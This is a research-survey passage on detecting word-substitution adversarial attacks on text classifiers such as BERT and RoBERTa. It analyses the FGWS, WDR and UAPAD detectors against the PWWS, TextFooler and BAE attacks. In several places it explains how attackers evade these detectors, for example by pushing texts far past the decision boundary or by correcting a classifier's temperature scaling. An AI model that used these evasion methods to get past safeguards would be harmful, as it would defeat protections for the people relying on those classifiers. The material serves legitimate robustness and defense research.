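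A rare substitute can also escape detection if it has no more frequent synonym or neighbour, or if the most frequent one doesn't undo its effect on the classifier. This often happens with misspellings, which are rare enough for FGWS to mark but aren't in WordNet. FGWS can correct them only if their GloVe vector is close to that of a suitable word. It changed "cheesey" to "cheesy" in one unaltered review. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes FGWS as suitable only for attacks that replace whole words.

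FGWS can even make an attack more effective. RoBERTa classified "the spark of special anime magic here is unmistakable and hard to resist" as positive with full confidence. PWWS replaced "magic" with "deception", "hard" with "laborious" and "resist" with "hold", which raised the negative probability to 84.4%. FGWS left all three substitutes in place and changed only "unmistakable", a word from the original sentence, to "subtle". This raised the negative probability to 97.8%, so FGWS did not flag the text.

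"Laborious" came from WordNet's synonyms for "hard", so "hard" should have been among the candidates for replacing it. FGWS probably left "laborious" unchanged because its frequency wasn't below δ. A higher δ could not have restored "resist", because "resist" is only about half as common as "hold" in the training set.

FGWS misses some attacks far more often than others. The table shows the share of attacked texts that it caught. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested FGWS on attacks against BERT at a fixed false positive rate of 10%. The Yelp row comes from *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark. The strict version of TextFooler, which uses the tighter similarity limits from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, changed BERT's label on too few SST-2 sentences for a test.

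| Dataset | PWWS | TextFooler | TextFooler, strict | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2% | 84.6% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| AG's News | 91.0% | 82.4% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Yelp | 88.9% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 62.4% |
| SST-2 | 79.9% | 60.8% | – | 34.7% |

Yoo, Jang and colleagues attribute the weak results on BAE and the strict TextFooler to FGWS's reliance on rare words. For BAE, this explanation does not fit well with the word counts from Hauser and colleagues. On AG's News, BAE's median substitute occurred 4 times in the training set, compared with 24 for PWWS, so BAE's substitutes should have been at least as easy for FGWS to mark.

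A likelier explanation is that FGWS can mark many of BAE's substitutes but can't undo them. Most of the words BAE takes from BERT are not synonyms of the original, so replacing one with its own most frequent synonym does not restore the original meaning. PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, which FGWS can use to recover the original meaning.

The benchmark also tuned δ separately for each attack, which gave FGWS more help than it had in Mozes and colleagues' tests. FGWS still missed more than a third of BAE's texts on every dataset.

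### Results against RoBERTa and the comparison with DISP

Mozes and colleagues compared FGWS with DISP, a detector that Zhou, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019). DISP uses one BERT model to judge from context whether each word has been altered. For each word flagged as altered, a second BERT model estimates the original word's vector from the two words on either side, and DISP inserts the word with the nearest vector. Its training examples include misspellings and replaced words.

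The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts before and after each detector's replacements, followed by each detector's F1 score. The detectors had almost equal false positive rates, so their F1 scores can be compared.

| Dataset and attack | Accuracy under attack | After DISP | After FGWS | F1, DISP | F1, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 87.3% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
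| IMDb, prioritised | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| IMDb, genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| IMDb, PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 82.3% |
| SST-2, random | 87.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| SST-2, prioritised | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| SST-2, genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 69.6% | 74.2% |

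FGWS does best against the prioritised attack on both datasets. Mozes and colleagues tuned δ on that attack, which may have helped. But DISP was not tuned on it and also does best against it, so the attack is probably just easier to detect.

On IMDb, FGWS has its lowest F1 on PWWS, which uses the least rare substitutes of the four attacks, as we would expect if FGWS misses common substitutes. The pattern doesn't hold on SST-2, where FGWS does worst on the genetic attack, even though its substitutes are rarer than those of PWWS. The genetic attack had a looser limit on word similarity on that dataset, so its substitutes may have been too different from the original words for synonym replacement to restore them. FGWS recovered only about 39% of the accuracy that RoBERTa lost to this attack, compared with 86% for the prioritised attack on IMDb.

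FGWS's largest lead over DISP is 13.0 points of F1, on the random attack against IMDb, which does RoBERTa little harm. On PWWS, it leads by 6.9 points on IMDb and 4.6 on SST-2. DISP is also weak on near-synonyms. Zhou and colleagues measured how well it located altered words in SST-2 sentences and found an F1 of about 91% for misspellings and 73% for random words, but only 51% for words close to the original in an embedding space. DISP can therefore handle misspellings, which FGWS was not designed for, as Mozes and colleagues acknowledge.

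### What a naive baseline shows about frequency

To test whether frequency was useful, Mozes and colleagues built a simpler detector called NWS (naive word substitutions). It replaces only words that never occur in the training set, choosing each replacement at random from related words that do. They compared it with FGWS on the CNN and the LSTM. Each cell gives the F1 of NWS, then that of FGWS.

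| Dataset and classifier | Random | Prioritised | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, CNN | 75.2% / 83.5% | 71.5% / 89.3% | 37.9% / 83.5% | 45.4% / 83.9% |
| IMDb, LSTM | 80.5% / 83.9% | 62.4% / 86.6% | 34.3% / 78.0% | 41.7% / 77.4% |
| SST-2, CNN | 71.4% / 69.2% | 54.8% / 67.8% | 49.9% / 60.3% | 55.1% / 63.9% |
| SST-2, LSTM | 69.2% / 62.2% | 54.9% / 67.3% | 51.2% / 62.8% | 55.9% / 63.4% |

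PWWS cut the CNN's accuracy on IMDb to 10.2%. NWS raised it to 27.4% and FGWS to 70.2%. Mozes and colleagues conclude that replacing infrequent words with their most frequent counterparts matters. But FGWS differs from NWS in two ways. It replaces rare words as well as unseen ones, and it picks the most frequent candidate instead of a random one.

The first difference probably explains much of the gap. If unseen words count as having a log frequency of zero, the published means imply that only about 5% to 11% of the substitutes from PWWS and the genetic attack on IMDb were unseen. NWS could not replace the rest. On SST-2, the share was roughly 26% to 35%, and the gap between the detectors is much smaller. For the random attack on SST-2, where almost half of the substitutes were unseen, NWS has the higher F1 on both classifiers.

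It is therefore unclear how much FGWS gains by choosing the most frequent candidate. Comparing it with a detector that marks the same words but replaces them with random related words would measure that gain directly.

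## WDR, a detector that tests every word

FGWS can undo a substitution only if the substitute is rare. WDR (word-level differential reaction), the detector from Mosca and colleagues, instead replaces each word in turn with an unknown-word token and records the classifier's output. Attacks usually replace few words, so those words must strongly affect the new label. This method needs no frequency list or synonyms, but it has to test every word because any of them could be a substitute.

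### The formula and an example

Let y* be the class that the victim classifier f predicts for a text x, and let x∖xᵢ be the same text with word i hidden. Writing f(·)_y for the logit of class y, the value for word i is:

WDR(xᵢ, f) = f(x∖xᵢ)_y* − max over y ≠ y* of f(x∖xᵢ)_y

This is the predicted class's margin over the highest-scoring other class when the word is hidden. A value below zero means that hiding this one word changes the label. The formula works for any number of classes because it compares only these two scores.

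The "tough trash" review, for which an attack changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive, shows how an original text differs from an attacked one. The table gives the margin of the predicted class with nothing hidden, then with one word hidden at a time.

| Hidden word | Original review | Attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
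| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

With "tough" hidden, the logit is −1.50 for the positive class and 2.14 for the negative class, so the value is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64 and the classifier returns to its original label, negative. Hiding "silly" also restores that label. In the original review, even hiding "worst" leaves a margin of 3.43.

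The two substitutes also depend on each other. If the rest of the review is unchanged, hiding "worst" in the original and "tough" in the attacked version leaves two texts that differ only in "sick" and "silly". The classifier labels both negative, with margins of 3.43 and 3.64. Without "tough", "silly" doesn't weaken the negative prediction, which helps explain why hiding a single word can undo the attack.

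### The same test that PWWS uses

PWWS hides words in the same way to measure their saliency, as *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) points out. It tests an unaltered text to find where a substitution might work, whereas WDR looks for places in a suspicious text where one has already worked.

WDR measures the margin that remains after a word is hidden, rather than the fall in probability that PWWS uses. Hiding "worst" in the original review halves the margin but lowers the probability of the negative class only from 99.9% to 96.9%, a saliency of 0.03. Hiding "tough" in the attacked review lowers the probability of the positive class from 98.2% to 2.6%, a saliency of 0.96.

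This kind of test is called leave-one-out, and researchers had already used it to detect attacks on images. *ML-LOO* (2019) masked one feature of an image at a time and found that the resulting importance scores were more spread out in attacked images.

### Training the detector

WDR doesn't simply flag every text with a value below zero. Mosca and colleagues train a second classifier to recognise the pattern of values in three steps:

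1. Attack a set of texts to obtain an altered version of each.
2. Calculate the WDR values for every original and altered text.
3. Train the detector on the values, with "original" and "adversarial" as the labels.

The detector receives the values in sorted order, with zeros added so that every list has the same length. Mosca and colleagues explain in their conference slides that ascending order makes the pattern appear whichever words the attack replaced. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of sorting similar margins in their own detector. For PWWS attacks on BERT, sorting raised a small neural network's accuracy from 88.3% to 94.6% on IMDb and from 94.2% to 95.8% on AG's News.

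The main version of WDR uses XGBoost to combine 29 decision trees, each at most three decisions deep. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 original IMDb reviews and 1,500 reviews that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Across the six types of detector they compared on this task, F1 ranged from 90.4% for a simple neural network to 92.4% for XGBoost, so the choice of detector mattered little.

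The detector flags a text when it estimates the probability of an attack at more than 50%. Lowering this threshold to 15% raises the share of attacked reviews the detector catches from 95.2% to 98.4%, but also raises the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. On a site with few attacks, moderators would have about two-thirds more false alarms to check. Mosca and colleagues describe the drop in performance as small because F1 falls by only about two points.

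### What it costs

WDR queries the classifier W + 1 times for a text of W words, once with the full text and once with each word hidden in turn. A 300-word review therefore takes 301 queries, compared with two for FGWS. An attacker makes queries only for the texts they choose to attack, but the detector has to examine every text that arrives.

Zhang and colleagues suggest running several copies of the classifier in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Testing fewer words would reduce both. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* describes a detector that hides words one at a time and fills each gap with a language model's suggestions. Testing only the 30% of words with the largest gradients lowered F1 by no more than 0.5% in most of the 48 settings. However, computing gradients requires access to the classifier's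 internals, while WDR needs only its logits.

Training also requires attacked texts. At the earlier estimate of 1,812 queries for PWWS on a 300-word review, producing 1,500 attacked reviews would take about 2.7 million queries. New attacked texts would be needed for other attacks and datasets unless the detector already works on them.

### When the signal should weaken

If the effects of words add up, hiding a substitute lowers the margin by the amount that substitute contributes. The margin falls below zero only if that contribution is larger than the original margin. Suppose an attacked text has a margin of 1.0 for the wrong class. If one substitute contributes 2.5 logits, hiding it lowers the margin to −1.5. If five substitutes contribute 0.5 each, the total contribution is the same, but hiding any one of them leaves a margin of 0.5, so the label doesn't change.

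Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which makes detection easier because the margin is usually small. Putting back the last word replaced would always restore the old label, but replacing its substitute with an unknown-word token may not. The token removes any evidence the substitute gave for the wrong class without restoring the original word's evidence for the right one. If the classifier has learned little about the substitute and treats it as neutral, hiding it changes almost nothing. The text's values would still be low because its margin is small, and a trained detector can use that.

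WDR can also flag unaltered texts by mistake. If a reviewer writes only "A predictable sequel", the label probably depends on "predictable", so hiding that word may change the label just as hiding a substitute would. Short texts should produce more false alarms because they have fewer other words to support the label.

### Transfer to other attacks and datasets

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on IMDb and PWWS, then tested it in other settings without retraining it. The table shows averages over 30 random splits of the training data. Rotten Tomatoes is a collection of short film reviews, and IGA is an attack that uses a genetic algorithm. The victim classifier was BERT for Yelp and DistilBERT for the rest. The last column is estimated from the published F1 and recall.

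| Dataset and attack | F1 | Attacked texts caught | Unaltered texts flagged, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS (training setting) | 92.1% | 94.2% | 10% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 9% |
| IMDb, IGA | 88.5% | 95.5% | 18% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 20% |
| AG's News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% | 10% |
| AG's News, BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% | 33% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 89.4% | 85.3% | 6% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 95.9% | 97.5% | 6% |
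| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 36% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, IGA | 70.4% | 90.2% | 47% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 44% |

The detector trained on IMDb transfers well to AG's News, even though the task changes from sentiment to topic and the number of classes from two to four. A second detector, trained on AG's News, reached an F1 of 93.6% on that dataset, only half a point higher than the one trained on IMDb. Across both detectors, WDR had a higher F1 than FGWS in 22 of 28 tests.

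Changing the victim classifier had a larger effect on IMDb. F1 was 92.4% for BERT but about 84% for both the CNN and the LSTM. The detector trained on AG's News did better on that dataset, with 94.0% for the LSTM and 91.1% for the CNN.

The IMDb detector was trained only on PWWS, yet it caught a larger share of the IMDb texts altered by TextFooler, IGA and BAE than of those altered by PWWS. These results count against the claim by Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, that detectors based on a classifier's outputs often overfit to particular attacks. They cite WDR in this context but did not include it in their experiments.

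### False alarms on fragile texts

The results on Rotten Tomatoes fit the prediction about short texts. The detector still catches 82% to 90% of the attacked reviews, but it also flags more than a third of the unaltered ones. Mosca and colleagues give the same explanation, which is that a short text may contain a few words that matter as much to the label as an attack's substitutes do.

False alarms also lower the detector's F1 scores on BAE. On AG's News, the detector catches about the same share of attacked texts for BAE as for PWWS, but it flags roughly three times as many unaltered texts in the BAE test. This could be because the unaltered texts in each test were the originals of the attacked texts, as in the training procedure, rather than a random sample. BAE succeeds on few AG's News texts, so its originals would mostly be texts whose label depends on a few words.

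The prediction about many small substitutions is harder to check, because Mosca and colleagues don't break down their results by the number of words replaced. The detector missed about 15% of the texts that PWWS altered on Yelp, and the version trained on AG's News missed 23%. These misses could be due to substitutions whose effects are spread over many words, or to differences between the datasets. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about WDR might avoid relying on a few influential words, but they left attacks designed to evade the detector for future work.

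An attacker could also exploit the false alarms. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) shows that adding words to a text can make a detector report an attack while the classifier's label stays correct.

Two independent studies found the same weakness on short texts. The table shows WDR's accuracy on equal numbers of original texts and texts altered by PWWS, so guessing would score 50%. Each range covers three or four victim classifiers.

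| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Rusert |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 91.0–96.4% | 92.3–94.0% |
| IMDb | 80.1–94.6% | 80.3–88.2% |
| SST-2 | 71.5–78.7% | 64.0–80.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | – | 55.5–77.1% |

Rusert trained a separate detector for each dataset, so training on short texts doesn't remove the problem. But length is only part of the explanation. WDR is more accurate on AG's News than on IMDb, even though Zhang and colleagues count an average of 43 words in the news texts and 215 in the reviews. A news item probably has several words that indicate its topic, so hiding one rarely changes the label, whereas the sentiment of a 20-word SST-2 sentence can depend on a single adjective.

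Rusert's IMDb results are also lower than those of Mosca and colleagues. For DistilBERT under PWWS, Rusert reports an accuracy of 80.3%, while Mosca and colleagues report an F1 of about 92%. Accuracy and F1 are nearly equal on balanced data like this, so the difference in measure can't explain a gap of 12 points.

A different measure of word importance doesn't solve the problem of short texts either. Huber and colleagues trained detectors on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. In principle, this helps when several substitutes together change the classifier's prediction. Against PWWS attacks on an LSTM, their best detector reached an F1 of 96% on IMDb but only 77% on SST-2, whose texts are shorter.

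Filling the gap left by a hidden word improves detection somewhat. The detector from Zhang and colleagues has RoBERTa suggest three words for each gap and counts how often the label changes. Its accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS was 77.8% to 83.7%, 4 to 11 points higher than WDR's, depending on the classifier. When they left the gaps unfilled on AG's News, their detector scored about 1 to 5 points lower, roughly the same as WDR.

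### What the detector learned

Mosca and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output, to find out which values the detector relied on. The first three values in the sorted list mattered most, and values below zero made the detector more likely to report an attack. The paper calls these the "largest" values, but they are the lowest in the ascending order described in the slides. Mosca and colleagues think only a few values matter because two or three substitutions are enough to change the classifier's label for most texts.

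However, a low value can also come from a margin that was already small. The value is −0.5 if hiding a word lowers a margin of 4.0 by 4.5, but also if it lowers a margin of 0.5 by only 1.0. The detector may therefore be recognising texts close to the decision boundary as well as words with an unusually large effect.

Words that the attack left alone can also become more influential. In the film review, hiding "absolutely" lowers the margin by 0.03 in the original and by 3.23 in the attacked version. Tuck and Verma found a similar pattern in how far hiding a word moved a classifier's internal representation of the text. On average, the representation moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for unaltered ones, and the ratio was almost the same when they chose the words at random. If WDR's values behave the same way, part of its signal comes from the instability of the whole text.

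Zhang and colleagues argue that TextFooler's texts are especially easy to detect because they lie close to the decision boundary. Hiding an important word can easily push such a text back across it. But PWWS also stops as soon as the label changes, so closeness alone doesn't explain why WDR usually detects TextFooler's texts more reliably than PWWS's.

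## UAPAD and how close attacked texts lie to the decision boundary

UAPAD, the detector from Gao and colleagues, depends on small margins much more directly than WDR does, and it doesn't examine individual words. It assumes that attacked texts end up near the decision boundary. The third explanation for attack strength is the separate claim that texts that start near the boundary are easier to attack.

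Either claim could be true without the other. An attack might need one swap to flip a text classified at 70% confidence and five to flip one at 99.9%, but keep swapping words in both cases until the wrong label reached 95%. The number of swaps needed to flip the label would then depend heavily on the starting distance, but neither attacked text would end near the boundary.

### Texts that start near the boundary

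Lowering the thriller review's starting margin cut the number of swaps needed from three to one because each swap still had the same effect. Real texts also differ in how much a swap can change the margin. In examples from Yin and colleagues, BERT classified a news item about the Steelers, an American football team, with 100% probability and an item about the technology company Cisco with 71%. Both labels changed after one swap, from "rock" to "trembles" in the first item and from "company" to "firm" in the second.

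There is little direct evidence from larger samples. Raina and Gales (2023) come closest to a test in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*. For each text, they found the smallest change in meaning that let TextFooler flip the label. They measured the change by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between word vectors and between sentence vectors, and called a text "attackable" if a distance below 0.15 was enough.

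They then tried to identify the attackable texts for Electra, a pretrained language model, without attacking it. One method chose the texts on which Electra was least confident. The other used small neural networks trained on three different classifiers' internal representations of texts that TextFooler had already attacked. On SST-2, the confidence method had an F1 of 24.4% and the neural networks had 46.1%. On tweets sorted into six emotions, the scores were 45.7% and 51.6%.

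Confidence may be even less informative than these scores suggest. If about 14% of the SST-2 texts were attackable, flagging every text would also give an F1 of 24.4%. Raina and Gales report the best F1 over all thresholds, so the best thresholds could be ones that flag nearly every text. That would explain why the average confidence of the three other classifiers scored 24.3%, almost the same as Electra's own confidence.

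How texts rank by ease of attack also depends heavily on the attack. A text's starting margin is the same for every attack, so if it largely determined how easy a text is to attack, roughly the same texts should be easy for TextFooler and BAE to attack. But the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.03 and 0.17 across three classifiers and two datasets. Part of the disagreement may come from how the attacks measure distance, because TextFooler limits both word and sentence distance, while BAE limits only sentence distance.

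On SST-2, TextFooler fooled BERT on 80.7% of the texts BERT had classified correctly, the genetic attack IGA on 80.6%, PWWS on 78.2% and BAE on 63.9%. At least one of the four succeeded on 96.1% of these texts. The remaining 3.9% resisted all four, compared with about 0.3% expected if the attacks' successes were independent. Some texts are therefore hard for every attack, perhaps partly because they have a large starting margin. But most texts that resist one attack are still vulnerable to another. Raina and Gales attribute this to the attacks' different substitutes and constraints, which is closer to the explanation based on the supply of synonyms.

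None of these results relates starting confidence to the number of words an attack has to replace, although the effect should be clearest there, judging by the thriller example. The smallest change in meaning isn't a good substitute for that number, because a single swap can change the meaning of a short sentence a lot.

### Confidence depends on the scale of the logits

Confidence is also a poor way to compare how far texts lie from the decision boundary in different classifiers. A classifier's user can divide all its logits by a positive constant, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The highest logit stays the highest, so the predicted labels and the decision boundary don't change. But a temperature far below 1 pushes confidence towards 100%, and a very high one pushes it towards 50% when there are two classes.

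In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) did this to DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and attacked it on short film reviews. The table shows its accuracy under three attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.0% throughout.

| Version of the classifier | Average confidence, unaltered reviews | PWWS | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
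| Original | 97.08% | 20.4% | 17.8% | 31.4% |
| Overconfident | 99.98% | 59.3% | 54.4% | 37.7% |
| Underconfident | 50.00007% | 25.2% | 21.0% | 31.2% |
| Overconfident, attacker corrects the scale | – | 20.5% | 17.8% | 31.4% |

The overconfident version seems almost three times as robust against PWWS, though it gives every text the same label as the original. The attack fails more often because it can no longer measure the effect of its swaps. Suppose a developer multiplies the thriller review's logits by 100, which raises its margin from 3.0 to 300. Replacing "gripping" would lower the margin to 160 and replacing "little" would lower it only to 280, but a computer would store the probability as exactly 1 in both cases. PWWS would then measure a fall of zero for both words, so it could not rank them.

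An attacker can get around this by choosing a temperature that makes the probabilities match the classifier's accuracy on some labelled texts. The attacker then uses the corrected probabilities to find altered texts and submits them to the unmodified classifier. This removes almost all of the apparent robustness (last row).

The underconfident version was no easier to attack than the original, even though its average confidence puts every review next to the boundary. A margin is meaningful only relative to how far word swaps can move it. Comparing confident and unconfident texts within one classifier is still reasonable, because with two classes a change of temperature doesn't alter the texts' ranking by confidence.

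Raina and colleagues also tried raising the temperature during training. This brings the class probabilities closer together, so the model learns logits that are further apart. With a training temperature of 200, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, even after they corrected the scale. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

They suggest that the greater distance to the boundary makes attacks harder. Training at a different temperature is the closest thing to an experiment that moves all the starting margins at once, and the result supports the claim that texts which start near the boundary are easier to attack. But it may also have changed how strongly the classifier reacts to each swap, so the gain can't be attributed to distance alone.

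### A single vector that changes most labels

There is better evidence that attacked texts end near the boundary. On the same film reviews, the original DeBERTa gave its predicted class an average probability of 97.1% before the PWWS attack and 86.0% after it. The attacked reviews are closer to the boundary on average, though 86% is still some way past it. The last swap often moves a text further past the boundary than necessary, as in the "tough trash" review.

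UAPAD detects this closeness with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single fixed vector that changes a classifier's label for most inputs when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated such vectors for image models in 2017. UAPAD adds the vector to the embeddings of a text's words, so the altered input no longer corresponds to any real words.

Some researchers explain geometrically why one vector can work on thousands of unrelated texts. They argue that, for most of the data, the shortest way across the decision boundary lies within the same small set of directions, so a vector in one of those directions moves most inputs towards another label.

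The vector is a property of the classifier, so Gao and colleagues can compute it without the classifier's training data. They do need full access to the classifier, because the method uses gradients. It works as follows:

1. Fix the classifier's weights and start with a random vector δ.
2. Take texts from an unrelated dataset. They used MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs.
3. Adjust the embeddings of these texts to raise the classifier's confidence, and keep only the inputs on which it exceeds 85%.
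4. Change δ by gradient ascent, so that adding it to all these inputs increases the classifier's total error. Rescale δ to a fixed length to keep it from growing.
5. Accept δ once it pushes most predictions to one fixed result.

The confidence requirement probably makes δ more useful. An input very close to the boundary would change label under many vectors, so it would be little help in finding a direction that works in general.

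The test itself takes one line. UAPAD flags a text x as attacked if

f(x) ≠ f(x + wδ)

where f gives the predicted label and w sets the strength of the perturbation. Gao and colleagues used w = 0.5 in every experiment and deliberately did not search for a better value, since a search would require the kind of data that the method is meant to do without.

### Why small margins change first

If adding the full vector δ lowers a text's margin by 4 logits and the effect is proportional to w, the margin falls by 2 at w = 0.5. The classifier gave the attacked sentence about the "impertinent odoriferous" comedy a 56.3% probability of being negative, a margin of about 0.25. The perturbation would take that margin to −1.75, so the label would change and UAPAD would flag the sentence. The original sentence was positive at 99.9%, a margin of 6.9, which would fall to 4.9 and leave the label unchanged.

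At w = 2, the margin would fall by 8 and both sentences would change label. UAPAD therefore needs a perturbation strong enough to flip most attacked texts but too weak to flip most unattacked ones. It will also wrongly flag any unaltered text that is hard to classify, because such a text has a small margin too.

If δ lowered every margin by the same amount, as in this simplified picture, testing at w = 0.5 would be equivalent to flagging every text with a margin below 2.0, or a probability below 88%. The vector would then add no information beyond the classifier's own confidence. UAPAD can do better than a confidence threshold only if the perturbation moves attacked texts further than unaltered texts with the same margin. Gao and colleagues compare UAPAD with four other detectors, but none of these uses the classifier's top probability alone, so we can't tell how much the vector contributes.

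The fixed result in the fifth step raises another difficulty. In a linear classifier with two classes, a vector that pushes positive texts towards the negative class would push negative texts further into the negative class, so UAPAD would miss every attack that turned a positive text negative. Yet only about 3% of unaltered and attacked texts failed to respond to the perturbation, so the vector must be able to change labels in both directions. This is possible because BERT isn't linear, but Gao and colleagues don't explain how it happens.

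They also leave the unresponsive 3% to future work. Some of these texts may have very large margins. For others, δ may be almost parallel to the nearest part of the boundary, so that even a strong perturbation doesn't move them across it. UAPAD would miss an attacked text in this second group, however close it was to the boundary.

### Two reasons for ending near the boundary

Gao and colleagues say that attacked texts lie near the decision boundary because attacks keep them similar to the originals. A text that has to stay similar can't move far, so it should end just past the boundary. Yin and colleagues instead attribute this to the usual stopping rule, which ends the search at the first wrong label. An attack with a different stopping rule might push a text much further past the boundary without changing it much more.

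Researchers usually stop an attack once the model's answer changes, even when they are interested in confidence. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes attacks on the confidence that language models state in words, and all of them stop at that point.

To separate the two explanations, Yin and colleagues added one condition to four ordinary attacks. The classifier's probability for the wrong label had to reach a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG's News and at 0.7 for SNLI, so that the classifier's average confidence would be about the same on attacked texts as on unaltered ones. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of 2.2 logits. The constraints on substitutes stayed the same.

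One result is that most texts could go that far. The table shows TextFooler's attacks on BERT with each stopping rule.

| Dataset | Success, stops at label change | Success, stops at threshold | Average queries, stops at label change | Average queries, stops at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.1% | 94.8% | 95 | 108 |
| Yelp | 93.8% | 93.7% | 476 | 496 |
| AG's News | 81.4% | 77.4% | 334 | 366 |
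| SNLI | 96.7% | 91.4% | 59 | 70 |

The threshold lowers BAE's success rate more, from 58.9% to 52.2% on SST-2 and from 64.0% to 51.3% on SNLI. BAE may have fewer damaging substitutes left once it reaches the boundary.

The examples show two ways to get past it. For the Steelers item, the attack kept "trembles" and also replaced "still" with "again", which raised the probability of the wrong label from 57% to 95%. For an item about a video game awards show, the ordinary attack replaced "Video" with "tv" and stopped at 57%. The other version instead replaced "Game" with "play" and reached 90% with that single swap.

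Far-boundary attacks preserved meaning almost as well as ordinary ones. The workers rated meaning preservation on SST-2 at an average of 3.96 out of 5 for ordinary attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones. On Yelp, the averages were 4.11 and 4.08. The number of grammatical errors relative to the originals rose by only 1 to 2%. These figures combine three attacks, so the drop could be larger for one of them.

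Texts can therefore be about as similar to the originals and still be classified with over 90% confidence. Staying similar doesn't require them to be near the boundary, at least under the constraints of these attacks. The stopping rule better explains most of the closeness, so an attacker who can read the classifier's probabilities can remove this trace with little downside.

### What happens to the detectors

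A detector that relies on attacked texts lying close to the decision boundary should have more trouble catching those that lie far from it. The simplest such detector flags a text when the classifier's top probability is low. Yin and colleagues compared it with FGWS, their own detector ADDMU, and RDE, a detector from Yoo, Jang and colleagues that flags a text if few texts of the predicted class have a similar internal representation.

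The table gives the F1 for ordinary attacks on BERT, then for far-boundary attacks. The detectors could flag at most 10% of unaltered texts, and the figures are averages of three runs.

| Detector | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, BAE | Yelp, TextFooler | Yelp, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 73.6% → 44.2% | 58.3% → 21.1% | 80.4% → 75.0% | 76.7% → 77.2% |
| RDE | 72.8% → 45.0% | 57.3% → 30.2% | 79.2% → 44.6% | 74.5% → 75.4% |
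| FGWS | 72.8% → 72.0% | 51.0% → 31.4% | 72.7% → 78.0% | 66.7% → 64.3% |
| ADDMU | 75.8% → 72.2% | 58.9% → 64.1% | 83.5% → 79.7% | 79.5% → 81.9% |

The stopping-rule explanation predicts the drops on SST-2. RDE doesn't use the top probability, but its performance drops almost as much as that of the detector that does. Yin and colleagues suggest that RDE in effect approximates the classifier's probabilities. RDE is far more complicated than the other detector but did worse in most of their tests on ordinary attacks.

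On Yelp, the top probability helps detect even attacked reviews that lie far from the decision boundary. BERT is probably very confident about most Yelp reviews. If nine in ten unaltered reviews have a probability above 98%, a detector can flag everything below 98%, including an attacked review at 92%, and stay within its limit on false alarms. Texts that meet a threshold of 0.9 are far from the boundary in absolute terms, but they can still be closer to it than most unaltered texts.

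FGWS relies on substitutes being rare. Mozes and colleagues found this for every attack they tested, and continuing an attack doesn't make its substitutes more common. Across the study's four datasets and two word-substitution attacks, FGWS's F1 rose for far-boundary examples in five of eight cases. One likely reason is that FGWS needs a large fall in the predicted class's probability, which can fall by at most 57 percentage points if it starts at 57% but by much more if it starts at 95%. A longer search may also insert more rare words for FGWS to replace.

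The large exception is BAE on SST-2, where FGWS falls from 51.0% to 31.4%. This test had only 164 far-boundary texts, but the drop is too large to be due to sampling error. Yin and colleagues do not examine the cause, but FGWS already has trouble undoing BAE's substitutes, and it would have more if the longer search favoured words with a stronger and less reversible effect.

### "Worse than random guess"

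Yin and colleagues say existing detectors perform worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They compare the detectors' F1 scores with 50%, the score a detector would get by flagging each text on a coin toss. But that detector would wrongly flag half of the unaltered texts, whereas the tested detectors were allowed to flag only a tenth of them.

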